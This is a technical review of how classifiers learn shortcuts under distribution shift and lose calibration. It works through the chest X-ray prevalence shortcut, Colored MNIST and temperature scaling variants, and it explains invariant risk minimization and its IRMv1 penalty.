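# Keeping predictions accurate and calibrated when training data are biased: invariant learning, stable classifiers and debiasing

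## Shortcuts, shifted data and calibrated probabilities

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as chest X-rays, into classes, usually with a probability for each answer. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which engineers fit to a collection of labelled examples called the training data. The usual method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network to minimize its average loss on those examples. The loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. ERM takes no account of why a cue goes with a label. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

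When such a cue fails, the model's answers are wrong but its probabilities often stay high, because they reflect how well the cue worked in training. A doctor who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to double-check then gets no warning. Invariant learning addresses this problem by searching for relations that hold in every source of data, debiasing methods by cancelling the influence of a known misleading cue, and calibration methods by bringing stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies.

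### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. Engineers usually test a classifier by shuffling the data, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest, so the test data follow the same distribution as the training data and are called in-distribution (ID). Data from another hospital, a later year or a different make of scanner are generally out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. When the data come from several known sources, each source with its own distribution is an environment, or domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) objected to shuffling in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because mixing the sources discards information about how the data vary between them, which is what distinguishes stable relations from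 accidental ones.

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift the inputs P(X) change, while P(Y | X), the chance of each label for a given input, stays fixed. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside warning system, gives the example of patients at a specialist heart centre, who may have higher levels of a blood marker of heart strain than patients at a general hospital. Such differences are common. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that in each pair, 18 to 29 of 48 variables differed significantly in all four of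 mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A perfect model of P(Y | X) would stay calibrated under covariate shift, but real models give the same score to patients with different risks. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.3 to a group in which half the patients are younger, with a true risk of 0.2, and half are older, with a true risk of 0.4. At a hospital that admits only the older patients, 40% of those with a score of 0.3 fall ill, though nobody's individual risk has changed.

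In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the appearance of each class, stays fixed. For a disease, P(Y) is the prevalence, the share of positive cases, which can vary widely. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* used test data from three sources, in which 27 of 103, 36 of 78 and 447 of 449 cases were malignant. The correct probability for an image depends on prevalence because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence in the image by the prior odds of disease. For example, an X-ray might deserve a score of 0.5 at a hospital where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia. If the prevalence falls to 1.2% and sick and healthy lungs look the same as before, the correct score for that X-ray is about 0.023.

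Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X), the relation that a classifier estimates. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of two centres that use different grading scales, so the same image would be labelled differently at each. Treatment can also cause concept shift, because patients with identical readings deteriorate less often at a hospital that intervenes earlier. Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found that a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019 fell into two periods, before and after the hospital changed to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. The models they trained to predict deaths in hospital lost performance with the change.

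### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Data from different hospitals tend to differ in all of these ways at once, and a network can exploit the differences. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

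Much of the 0.931 reflected which hospital an X-ray came from rather than the state of the lungs. A network trained to recognise the source hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used features across most of the picture, including a metal token that technicians place in the corner. One hospital had almost thirty times the prevalence of the other, so ranking X-rays by their hospital's prevalence alone scored 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help within a single hospital, and there the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

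Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. The comparison is strong evidence that the prevalence gap caused the failure, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there were positive.

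The predicted probabilities were also badly calibrated. In a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, the slope should be 1. It was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai made predictions for NIH, and 10.4 when one trained at NIH made predictions for Mount Sinai. Label shift alone would produce distortions like these. But part of the difference in prevalence was probably concept shift, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

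A cue such as the metal token is a shortcut, meaning a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. Many papers call it a spurious or unstable feature. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) formally defines a feature as stable if, once its value is known, the environment gives no further information about the label, and as unstable otherwise.

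Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used "shortcut" for the decision rule instead of the feature, and defined it as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They showed why ordinary testing misses shortcuts with a toy example, a network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and the network learned the positions. It classified new images with the same layout very well but did no better than guessing when the layout changed. A test set with the training layout cannot distinguish a rule about position from a rule about shape, and collecting more images with that layout does not help.

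Recent models still rely on shortcuts of this kind. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two common network designs on one hospital system's chest X-rays and tested them on another's. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, DenseNet-121's AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.810, while that of the initially weaker ResNet-50 fell only from 0.914 to 0.836. Heat maps of the regions behind DenseNet's confident detections highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct cases and all eight false alarms. The researchers suspect that many collapsed lungs in the training data followed the insertion of a catheter on that side. They acknowledge that heat maps from 26 images are weak evidence, and the AUCs for the first hospital system come from only 202 images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites similar findings that several models linking images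 with text relied on the chest drains used to treat a collapsed lung, and that all of them were poorly calibrated.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the cases given 0.8, 80% turn out positive. For a classifier f that outputs the probability of the positive class, with Y equal to 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, the condition is

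E[Y | f(X) = a] = a, for every score a that f produces.

The left-hand side is the share of positives among cases with score a. With many classes, it is easier to consider only the class the network chooses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the probability the network assigns to that class the confidence, and require that answers given with confidence p be right a fraction p of the time. Under either definition, calibration depends on both the model and the population, so the same network can be calibrated in New York and badly miscalibrated in Indiana.

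A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin and plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. The ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Large networks make most of their predictions with near-full confidence, which leaves other bins almost empty, so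 some researchers use bins with equal numbers of cases. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) found that the choice made no significant difference in its experiments.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) notes that always predicting the average label is perfectly calibrated. A program that answered "1.2%" for every NIH X-ray would have an ECE of zero but would never single out a patient. Useful scores also have to spread out towards 0 and 1, a quality statisticians call sharpness, while still matching the frequencies. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy, or a similar measure, alongside the ECE.

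Post-hoc recalibration corrects a trained network's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common method. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to best fit the held-out labels. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and a T below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. The ranking of the classes does not change, so neither does the accuracy.

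Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with a value from a step function that never decreases, chosen to minimise the squared difference between the new scores and the held-out labels. But the more flexible method doesn't always calibrate better. In Guo and colleagues' test on a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 4.99%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%.

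Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all come from one distribution, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues dropped. On held-out images from the first hospital system, the best T was between 0.746 and 0.820, which sharpens the probabilities. At the second system, average confidence on wrong answers rose for both networks and both diseases they studied. For ResNet-50 on fluid around the lungs, it rose from 0.721 to 0.764, while the ECE stayed at 0.181. The rise follows from using a T below 1, which makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones. The more informative result is that sharpening worked best on the first system's data but did not improve calibration for the second system's patients.

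### Colored MNIST, worked through

The exact strength of a shortcut in hospital data is never known, so Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they set the strength themselves. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and first labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained by ERM was 87.4% accurate on the training environments but 17.1% accurate at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

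A few lines of arithmetic reproduce the pattern. Reduce each image to its two cues, shape and colour, and suppose that both labels are equally common and the training environments equally large. On the pooled training data colour then agrees with the label 85% of the time. The two cues err independently, so Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them. When both point to the same label, the probability of that label is

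(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.6375 / 0.675 = 0.944.

When they point to different labels, the probability of the label that colour indicates is

(0.25 × 0.85) / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.2125 / 0.325 = 0.654.

The combined predictor thus always predicts the label that colour indicates, and shape only changes its confidence. It is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data, the best accuracy possible from these two cues. It is also perfectly calibrated on those data, so a reliability diagram would show two points, both on the diagonal. The cues agree in 67.5% of the images, where the predictor is right 94.4% of the time, and disagree in the other 32.5%, where it is right 65.4% of the time.

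At test the two cues agree in only 30% of the images. Both are right in 7.5% of all images and both wrong in 22.5%, so an answer with confidence 0.944 is right a quarter of the time. In the remaining 70% the cues disagree, and colour is the correct one in just 2.5% of all images, so an answer with confidence 0.654 is right 3.6% of the time. Accuracy is 10%. Average confidence is 0.3 × 0.944 + 0.7 × 0.654, or 74%. The calibration error is

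ECE = 0.3 × |0.250 − 0.944| + 0.7 × |0.036 − 0.654| = 0.64.

A predictor that uses only shape assigns a probability of 0.75 to the label the shape indicates. It is right 75% of the time in both training environments and at test, and its ECE is zero in all of them. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on greyscale images came close to this ideal, with 73.5% accuracy in training and 73.0% at test.

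An engineer who had only the pooled training data would pick the combined predictor without hesitation, since it is ten points more accurate and just as well calibrated. The trouble shows up when the same predictions are split by environment:

| Data | Colour agrees with label | Share right at confidence 0.944 | Share right at confidence 0.654 | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
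| Training environment A | 80% | 0.923 | 0.571 | 80% | 84.3% | 0.043 |
| Training environment B | 90% | 0.964 | 0.750 | 90% | 85.7% | 0.043 |
| A and B pooled | 85% | 0.944 | 0.654 | 85% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Test | 10% | 0.250 | 0.036 | 10% | 74.1% | 0.641 |

The predictor is overconfident in environment A and underconfident in environment B, and the two errors cancel exactly when the data are pooled. Calibration on pooled data therefore cannot be used to detect the shortcut, but calibration in each environment separately can. The signal is still easy to overlook, because an ECE of 4.3% would be considered good in most settings (Guo and colleagues found 4% to 10% typical of networks without recalibration), and it does not indicate that the error at test will be fifteen times as large. A clearer sign is that, at a confidence of 0.654, 57% of answers are right in environment A and 75% in environment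 B.

### The invariance condition

That observation turns into a definition. A predictor f is invariant if, for every score a,

E[Y | f(X) = a, environment e] is equal for all environments e in which the score a occurs.

This condition means that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of positives wherever it appears. The shape-only predictor satisfies it, but the combined predictor does not. Wald and colleagues illustrate a violation with two hospitals. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 0.9 probability of illness, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, which is reason to suspect that the model uses an unstable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues based their training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), on the same condition.

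Invariance is a slightly weaker condition than being calibrated in every environment. Yoshida and Naganuma point out that a model whose scores are off by the same 0.1 in every environment is still invariant. A single correction would then calibrate it in all of them, and Wald and colleagues proved that such a correction exists for every invariant binary classifier.

A predictor can pass the test on the training environments and still be poor. On Colored MNIST, a program that always answers 0.5 passes with an accuracy of 50%, so the test needs an accuracy requirement alongside it. The test also detects only shortcuts whose strength varies among the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the combined predictor would have passed and then failed on the test data exactly as before.

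The condition also compares nothing when two environments have no scores in common. The prevalence rule from the pneumonia study, turned into probabilities, gives 0.342 to every Mount Sinai X-ray and 0.012 to every NIH X-ray. It is calibrated at both hospitals and formally invariant, even though it is entirely a shortcut. If images from a third hospital resembled Mount Sinai's, every patient there would receive a 34.2% probability of pneumonia, whatever the state of their lungs.

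## Ordinary calibration methods on shifted data

Most calibration methods adjust a network's confidence without finding or removing shortcuts. They fit the adjustment to data from the training distribution, on the assumption that it will also suit later data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). As Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues summarize the results in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling worked on in-distribution data but often failed under even moderate shift. Researchers have since proposed many remedies and tested most of them on photographs that they had artificially blurred, darkened or covered in noise.

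### Corruption shifts and shortcut shifts

Blur and noise remove information from an image. This weakens the network's cues, but they still predict the right answer more often than chance. In a shortcut shift, the image stays clear but the relation between a cue and the label changes. In the worst case the relation reverses, as it did for colour in Colored MNIST.

Temperature scaling can in principle correct the first kind of shift, because a network that is right less often than before only needs lower confidence. It cannot correct a full reversal, because with two classes the confidence never drops below 0.5, however high the temperature. The combined shape-and-colour predictor is right only 10% of the time on the Colored MNIST test data, so even the best possible temperature, chosen using the test labels, would reduce its ECE only from 0.64 to 0.40.

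Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derived the same boundary for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the accounts on a social network, by averaging the features of each node's neighbours. The neighbours are a useful cue if most links join nodes of the same class. The share of links that do so is called the homophily, h. Suppose the model is calibrated on its training graph, so that a prediction with logit t has confidence σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) and is right with that probability. On a new graph it is right with probability σ(κt), where κ is a single number that depends on the shift. Extra noise in the features always puts κ between 0 and 1, so the model is overconfident, and a temperature of 1/κ calibrates it exactly.

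A change in homophily can do worse. With two classes,

κ = [(2h_new − 1)(1 + 4h_train(1 − h_train)ρ)] / [(2h_train − 1)(1 + 4h_new(1 − h_new)ρ)],

where ρ is the ratio of signal to noise in the features. Take h_train = 0.8 and ρ = 1. If homophily falls to 0.6, κ is 0.28 and a temperature of about 3.6 restores calibration. If it falls to 0.2, κ is −1. A prediction with confidence 0.88 is then right 12% of the time, and no positive temperature can correct it. Bahi checked the formula in simulations with homophily from 0.55 to 0.9, which confirm the overconfidence but stop short of the reversal.

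A single temperature can correct calibration under simple noise, but choosing it without labels from the noisy data can make calibration worse. Bahi added noise to five real graphs, and a single temperature fitted with labels from each noisy graph reduced the ECE to 0.024 or less on all of them. Without those labels, a temperature based on estimated accuracy raised the ECE on one graph from 0.085 to 0.432, because the estimated accuracy was 0.81 and the true accuracy was 0.38.

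### Eight image datasets with natural shifts

Corrupted photographs may be a poor guide to the shifts that deployed systems meet. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice:

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, 17 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
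| Entity30, 30 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs, 182 classes | One set of locations | Other locations |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Disease in chest X-rays | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | American images | French and Indian images |
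| Breast density in mammograms, 4 grades | One type of scanner | Other scanners and image types |
| DomainNet, 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

They tested every combination of five training methods and ten post-hoc methods. The baseline training method used ordinary cross-entropy loss. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes equally, which discourages near-certain predictions. Entropy regularisation penalises predictions that concentrate on one class, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. The fifth method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. The post-hoc methods included temperature scaling, isotonic regression (a later section covers a version for several domains) and energy-based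 scaling, which sets a separate temperature for each image. Besides the ECE, the researchers reported the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels and also improves when accuracy does.

Without post-hoc recalibration, training with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique did as well alone. After post-hoc recalibration, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

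For post-hoc methods, the most important factor was whether the calibration data included images unrelated to the task. Energy-based scaling uses some of these images, in this case photographs of textures such as fabric. Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had attributed to the formula an improvement that came from the extra images. They added the same textures to the other methods' calibration data, in a quantity equal to about 10% of the ordinary calibration set, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. Methods with the textures were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks. These methods did not differ significantly from one another, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent.

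With temperature scaling, the single temperature must rise to fit an "equally likely" label, which lowers the confidence of every prediction, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The textures thus add a fixed safety margin without helping the model recognise a shifted image. That would also explain why, on five of the tasks, the researchers found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration in-distribution.

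Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, improved calibration under shift whatever the recalibration method. A further comparison attributed the gain to the earlier training rather than to size, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped. Here the order of steps mattered. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging gave the lower error on shifted data, and fitting one temperature to the average gave the lower error in-distribution on most tasks. The likely explanation is that averaging lowers confidence wherever the models disagree, and a temperature fitted afterwards on familiar data removes that caution. The textures often made such averages worse. (Averaging a standard model with one built to resist shortcuts is a different technique, and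 has its own section.)

The practical advice is therefore to fine-tune a foundation model, and to skip special training losses if post-hoc recalibration will follow. For a single model, the advice is to use temperature scaling with a few unrelated images added. For an average of several models, it is to apply temperature scaling to each model first, without the extra images. Averaging foundation models calibrated this way gave the best results overall. The eight shifts mix changes in equipment, population and prevalence. Some may well weaken a shortcut, but the researchers did not identify a cue whose link to the label reverses in any of them.

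### A temperature for each input

A single temperature is a compromise when the calibration data come from several sources. Yu, Bates and colleagues illustrated this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) using ImageNet-C, which has photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With the clean originals, these make 76 domains. They fitted one temperature to the pooled data, and the calibration looked much better on the pool than on the individual domains because errors from different domains cancelled out. Errors cancelled in the same way in Colored MNIST, which hid the shortcut.

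Their method has three steps.

1. For each domain k, fit a temperature T_k to labelled held-out data from that domain alone.
2. Pass every held-out image x through the network and record Φ(x), the list of numbers in its last layer before the output. Label each list with the temperature of the image's domain, and use linear regression to find weights θ such that the weighted sum ⟨Φ(x), θ⟩ comes as close as possible to T_k.
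3. For a new image, compute ⟨Φ(x), θ⟩ and use the result as the temperature for that image.

The third step requires no labels or knowledge of where the image came from. For example, if blurred images needed a temperature of 2 and clean ones a temperature of 1, the regression gives a new, slightly blurred image a temperature between 1 and 2. More flexible regression methods did not significantly improve the results.

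The following results are for a ResNet-50 network on domains not used for calibration. Each figure is the average ECE over those domains, in per cent.

| Dataset | No recalibration | One temperature | Multi-domain temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

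The gain on the cell images is large, even though the method used only four calibration domains and was tested on 14 others. Average confidence also became a fair estimate of accuracy, differing from it by an average of 4.8 percentage points on the unseen cell domains, compared with 13.7 with a single temperature. The test on corrupted photographs was easier than it sounds, because the "unseen" severities, 2 to 4, lay between the severities used for calibration, 1 and 5.

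Yu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound has three terms: the error on the known domains, the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of known ones, and a term that is small only if one correction works for both the known and new domains. A reversed shortcut makes the last term large. A red 7 in the Colored MNIST test set looks the same as a red 7 in training, so Φ(x) is the same and the regression returns the same temperature, even though the link between colour and label has reversed. Roschewitz and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison, and described its need for calibration domains that cover the later shift as highly impractical.

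### Filtering out fine texture

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, changed the training instead, with a method that needs no information about the data the model will later be used on. They assume that shifts mostly alter an image's high-frequency content, such as grain and fine texture, and that networks use this content as a shortcut. If so, training on images without it should make the network rely on shapes.

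The filter works like strong JPEG compression. In each pass through the training data, the program picks 5% of the images at random and cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The program divides the strength of each pattern by a preset number, rounds the result and multiplies it by the same number. Weak patterns round to zero. The preset numbers are larger for fine patterns, so the filter removes mostly fine detail.

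Filtering alone makes the network underconfident on ordinary images, so a second step protects in-distribution calibration. Training proceeds by small updates against a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The program computes the gradient g_main of the main loss on the mixed images, and the gradient g_cal of a smooth version of the ECE on unfiltered images only. If their dot product is zero or positive, the update uses g_main as it stands. If it is negative, the update would worsen calibration, and the program uses

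g = g_main − [(g_main · g_cal) / ‖g_cal‖²] g_cal.

Suppose a network has two weights, with g_main = (−1, 2) and g_cal = (1, 0). The dot product is −1, so the formula gives g = (0, 2). The second weight changes as before, but the first, the only one that affects calibration here, does not change. Zhang and colleagues proved that the formula makes the smallest change to g_main that avoids raising the calibration loss. This guarantee holds for small steps and in-distribution data, but does not cover shifted data.

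Both parts proved necessary on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures are the ECE of a ResNet-50 in per cent:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 11.54 | 9.78 |
| Gradient correction only | 2.24 | 18.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 6.78 |

With a different network, DenseNet-121, the full method reduced the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 23.51% with ordinary training to 9.02%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 74.05% to 75.12%. On tumour images from a new hospital, it reduced the ECE from 12.23% to 2.36%. Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images, reached 2.62%. That difference is too small to show which is better, because an ablation in the same paper gives the new method an ECE of 1.14% on the same dataset. With a vision transformer, the ECE at the new hospital fell from 16.27% to 10.14%, but accuracy also fell,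 from 82.37% to 75.99%.

Simple temperature scaling had inconsistent effects in the same experiments. After ordinary training, it cut the ECE from 41.94% to 5.70% on satellite photographs from new regions and years, but raised it from 25.83% to 36.23% on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset.

Frequency-aware gradient rectification is meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, but its tests cover corruptions, new hospitals, cameras and regions, and changes of visual style, and none of them reverses a known cue. Heat maps from a few camera-trap photographs do suggest that the network attended more to the animals and less to the background. The filter would still miss many shortcuts, such as position and colour, because they are not fine texture. A red digit, for example, is still red after compression. On Office-Home, where the test images differ in style (such as clip art instead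 of photographs), the method had an ECE of 20.41%, or 13.93% with temperature scaling. Ordinary training with temperature scaling came close, at 15.11%.

### Clouds over satellite images

Ordinary calibration can also fail when the only shift is corruption of the inputs, if the corruption is severe enough. In August 2026 Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each for four tasks, such as recognising types of land. They added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

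On clean images, the satellite and general-purpose encoders were about equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 and nearly all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images per task did not improve calibration at this cloud level. The ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 with the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 with the general-purpose encoders. A classifier that is already well calibrated on clean images needs almost no correction there, so a temperature fitted on those images does not reflect the effect of clouds.

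Other remedies did little better. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at moderate severity, but for one encoder it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process, a type of classifier with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. Choosing the best-calibrated model in advance also fails, because the ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no correlation with the ranking under cloud (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement).

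The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption than the general-purpose encoders' features did, which may be why the satellite encoders' confidence stayed high. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one satellite encoder had stable features without being overconfident. If this explanation is right, any method that predicts a temperature from the features would probably work poorly, because a cloudy image would have much the same features as a clear one.

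### A language model on new question sets

The same problem affects language models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a task. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that ECE on held-out data is lowest early in fine-tuning, and that later training raises confidence much more than accuracy. Its method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration, uses validation data to choose that early point, saves a copy of the model there, and then continues training with two extra penalties. The first grows as the model's probabilities move away from the saved copy's. The second compares the model's probabilities with ones based on how close each example's features are to the average features of each class, using features computed by the saved copy.

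The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on SciQ, another science set, and on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The test questions differ from the training questions in difficulty and subject. Their text is not corrupted, and no known cue reverses, so this is not a demonstrated shortcut shift.

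| Test set | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | ECE, early anchor (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, early anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 18.25 | 9.25 | 79.81 | 77.59 |
| SciQ | 6.72 | 2.50 | 92.43 | 92.17 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.42 | 12.48 | 72.07 | 73.11 |

The method cut the ECE by about half on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA and by more on SciQ, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by two points. Label smoothing left the ECE on ARC-Challenge at 18.69%, and the strongest competing method there, which limits how much evidence the model can assign to an answer, reduced it to 11.14%. Xie and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a single temperature would have achieved. The anchored model's ECE was 1.67% on ARC-Easy itself, but more than five times as large on ARC-Challenge and more than seven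 times as large on CommonsenseQA.

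## Invariant risk minimization, measured by its calibration

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues based on the invariance condition, is a training method meant to produce a network that uses no shortcuts. Researchers have mostly judged IRM and its variants by accuracy on shifted data, but calibration is a more direct test of whether a model is invariant.

### The two-level objective

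IRM treats a network as two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a score. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that in every training environment no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

This is ERM with one added condition, which restricts Φ to features for which a single classifier is best in every environment. Under the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), the best classifier outputs the average label for each value of the features. The condition therefore requires each feature value to have the same average label in every environment.

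Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X₁ of variance σ², an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weights for predicting Y are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. No single pair of weights is best in both environments, so a representation that keeps both variables does not meet the condition. If Φ keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments, and it would still be 1 if X₂ later became pure noise.

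The condition is hard to enforce because checking it exactly for a single Φ requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Training a neural network makes many thousands of small changes to Φ, and these classifiers would have to be found again after each one.

### The IRMv1 penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier. In the example above, that penalty jumps at exactly the wrong place. As Φ shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on it, so the penalty stays high until X₂ disappears completely. They therefore fixed the classifier at the number 1, let Φ produce the score itself, and penalised the slope of the loss:

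minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. This version, called IRMv1, needs only one level of training.

The penalty is closely related to temperature scaling, because multiplying logits by w is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/w. With cross-entropy loss, the penalty is zero exactly when a temperature fitted separately in each environment would be 1. The combined shape-and-colour predictor on Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, since the slope of its loss with respect to w is +0.058 in the environment where it is overconfident and −0.058 in the one where it is underconfident. These slopes cancel on pooled data, but the penalty adds their squares, which sum to 0.0067. Ignoring colour raises the total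 training loss by 0.42, so the shape-only predictor has the lower penalized loss only if λ is above about 62.

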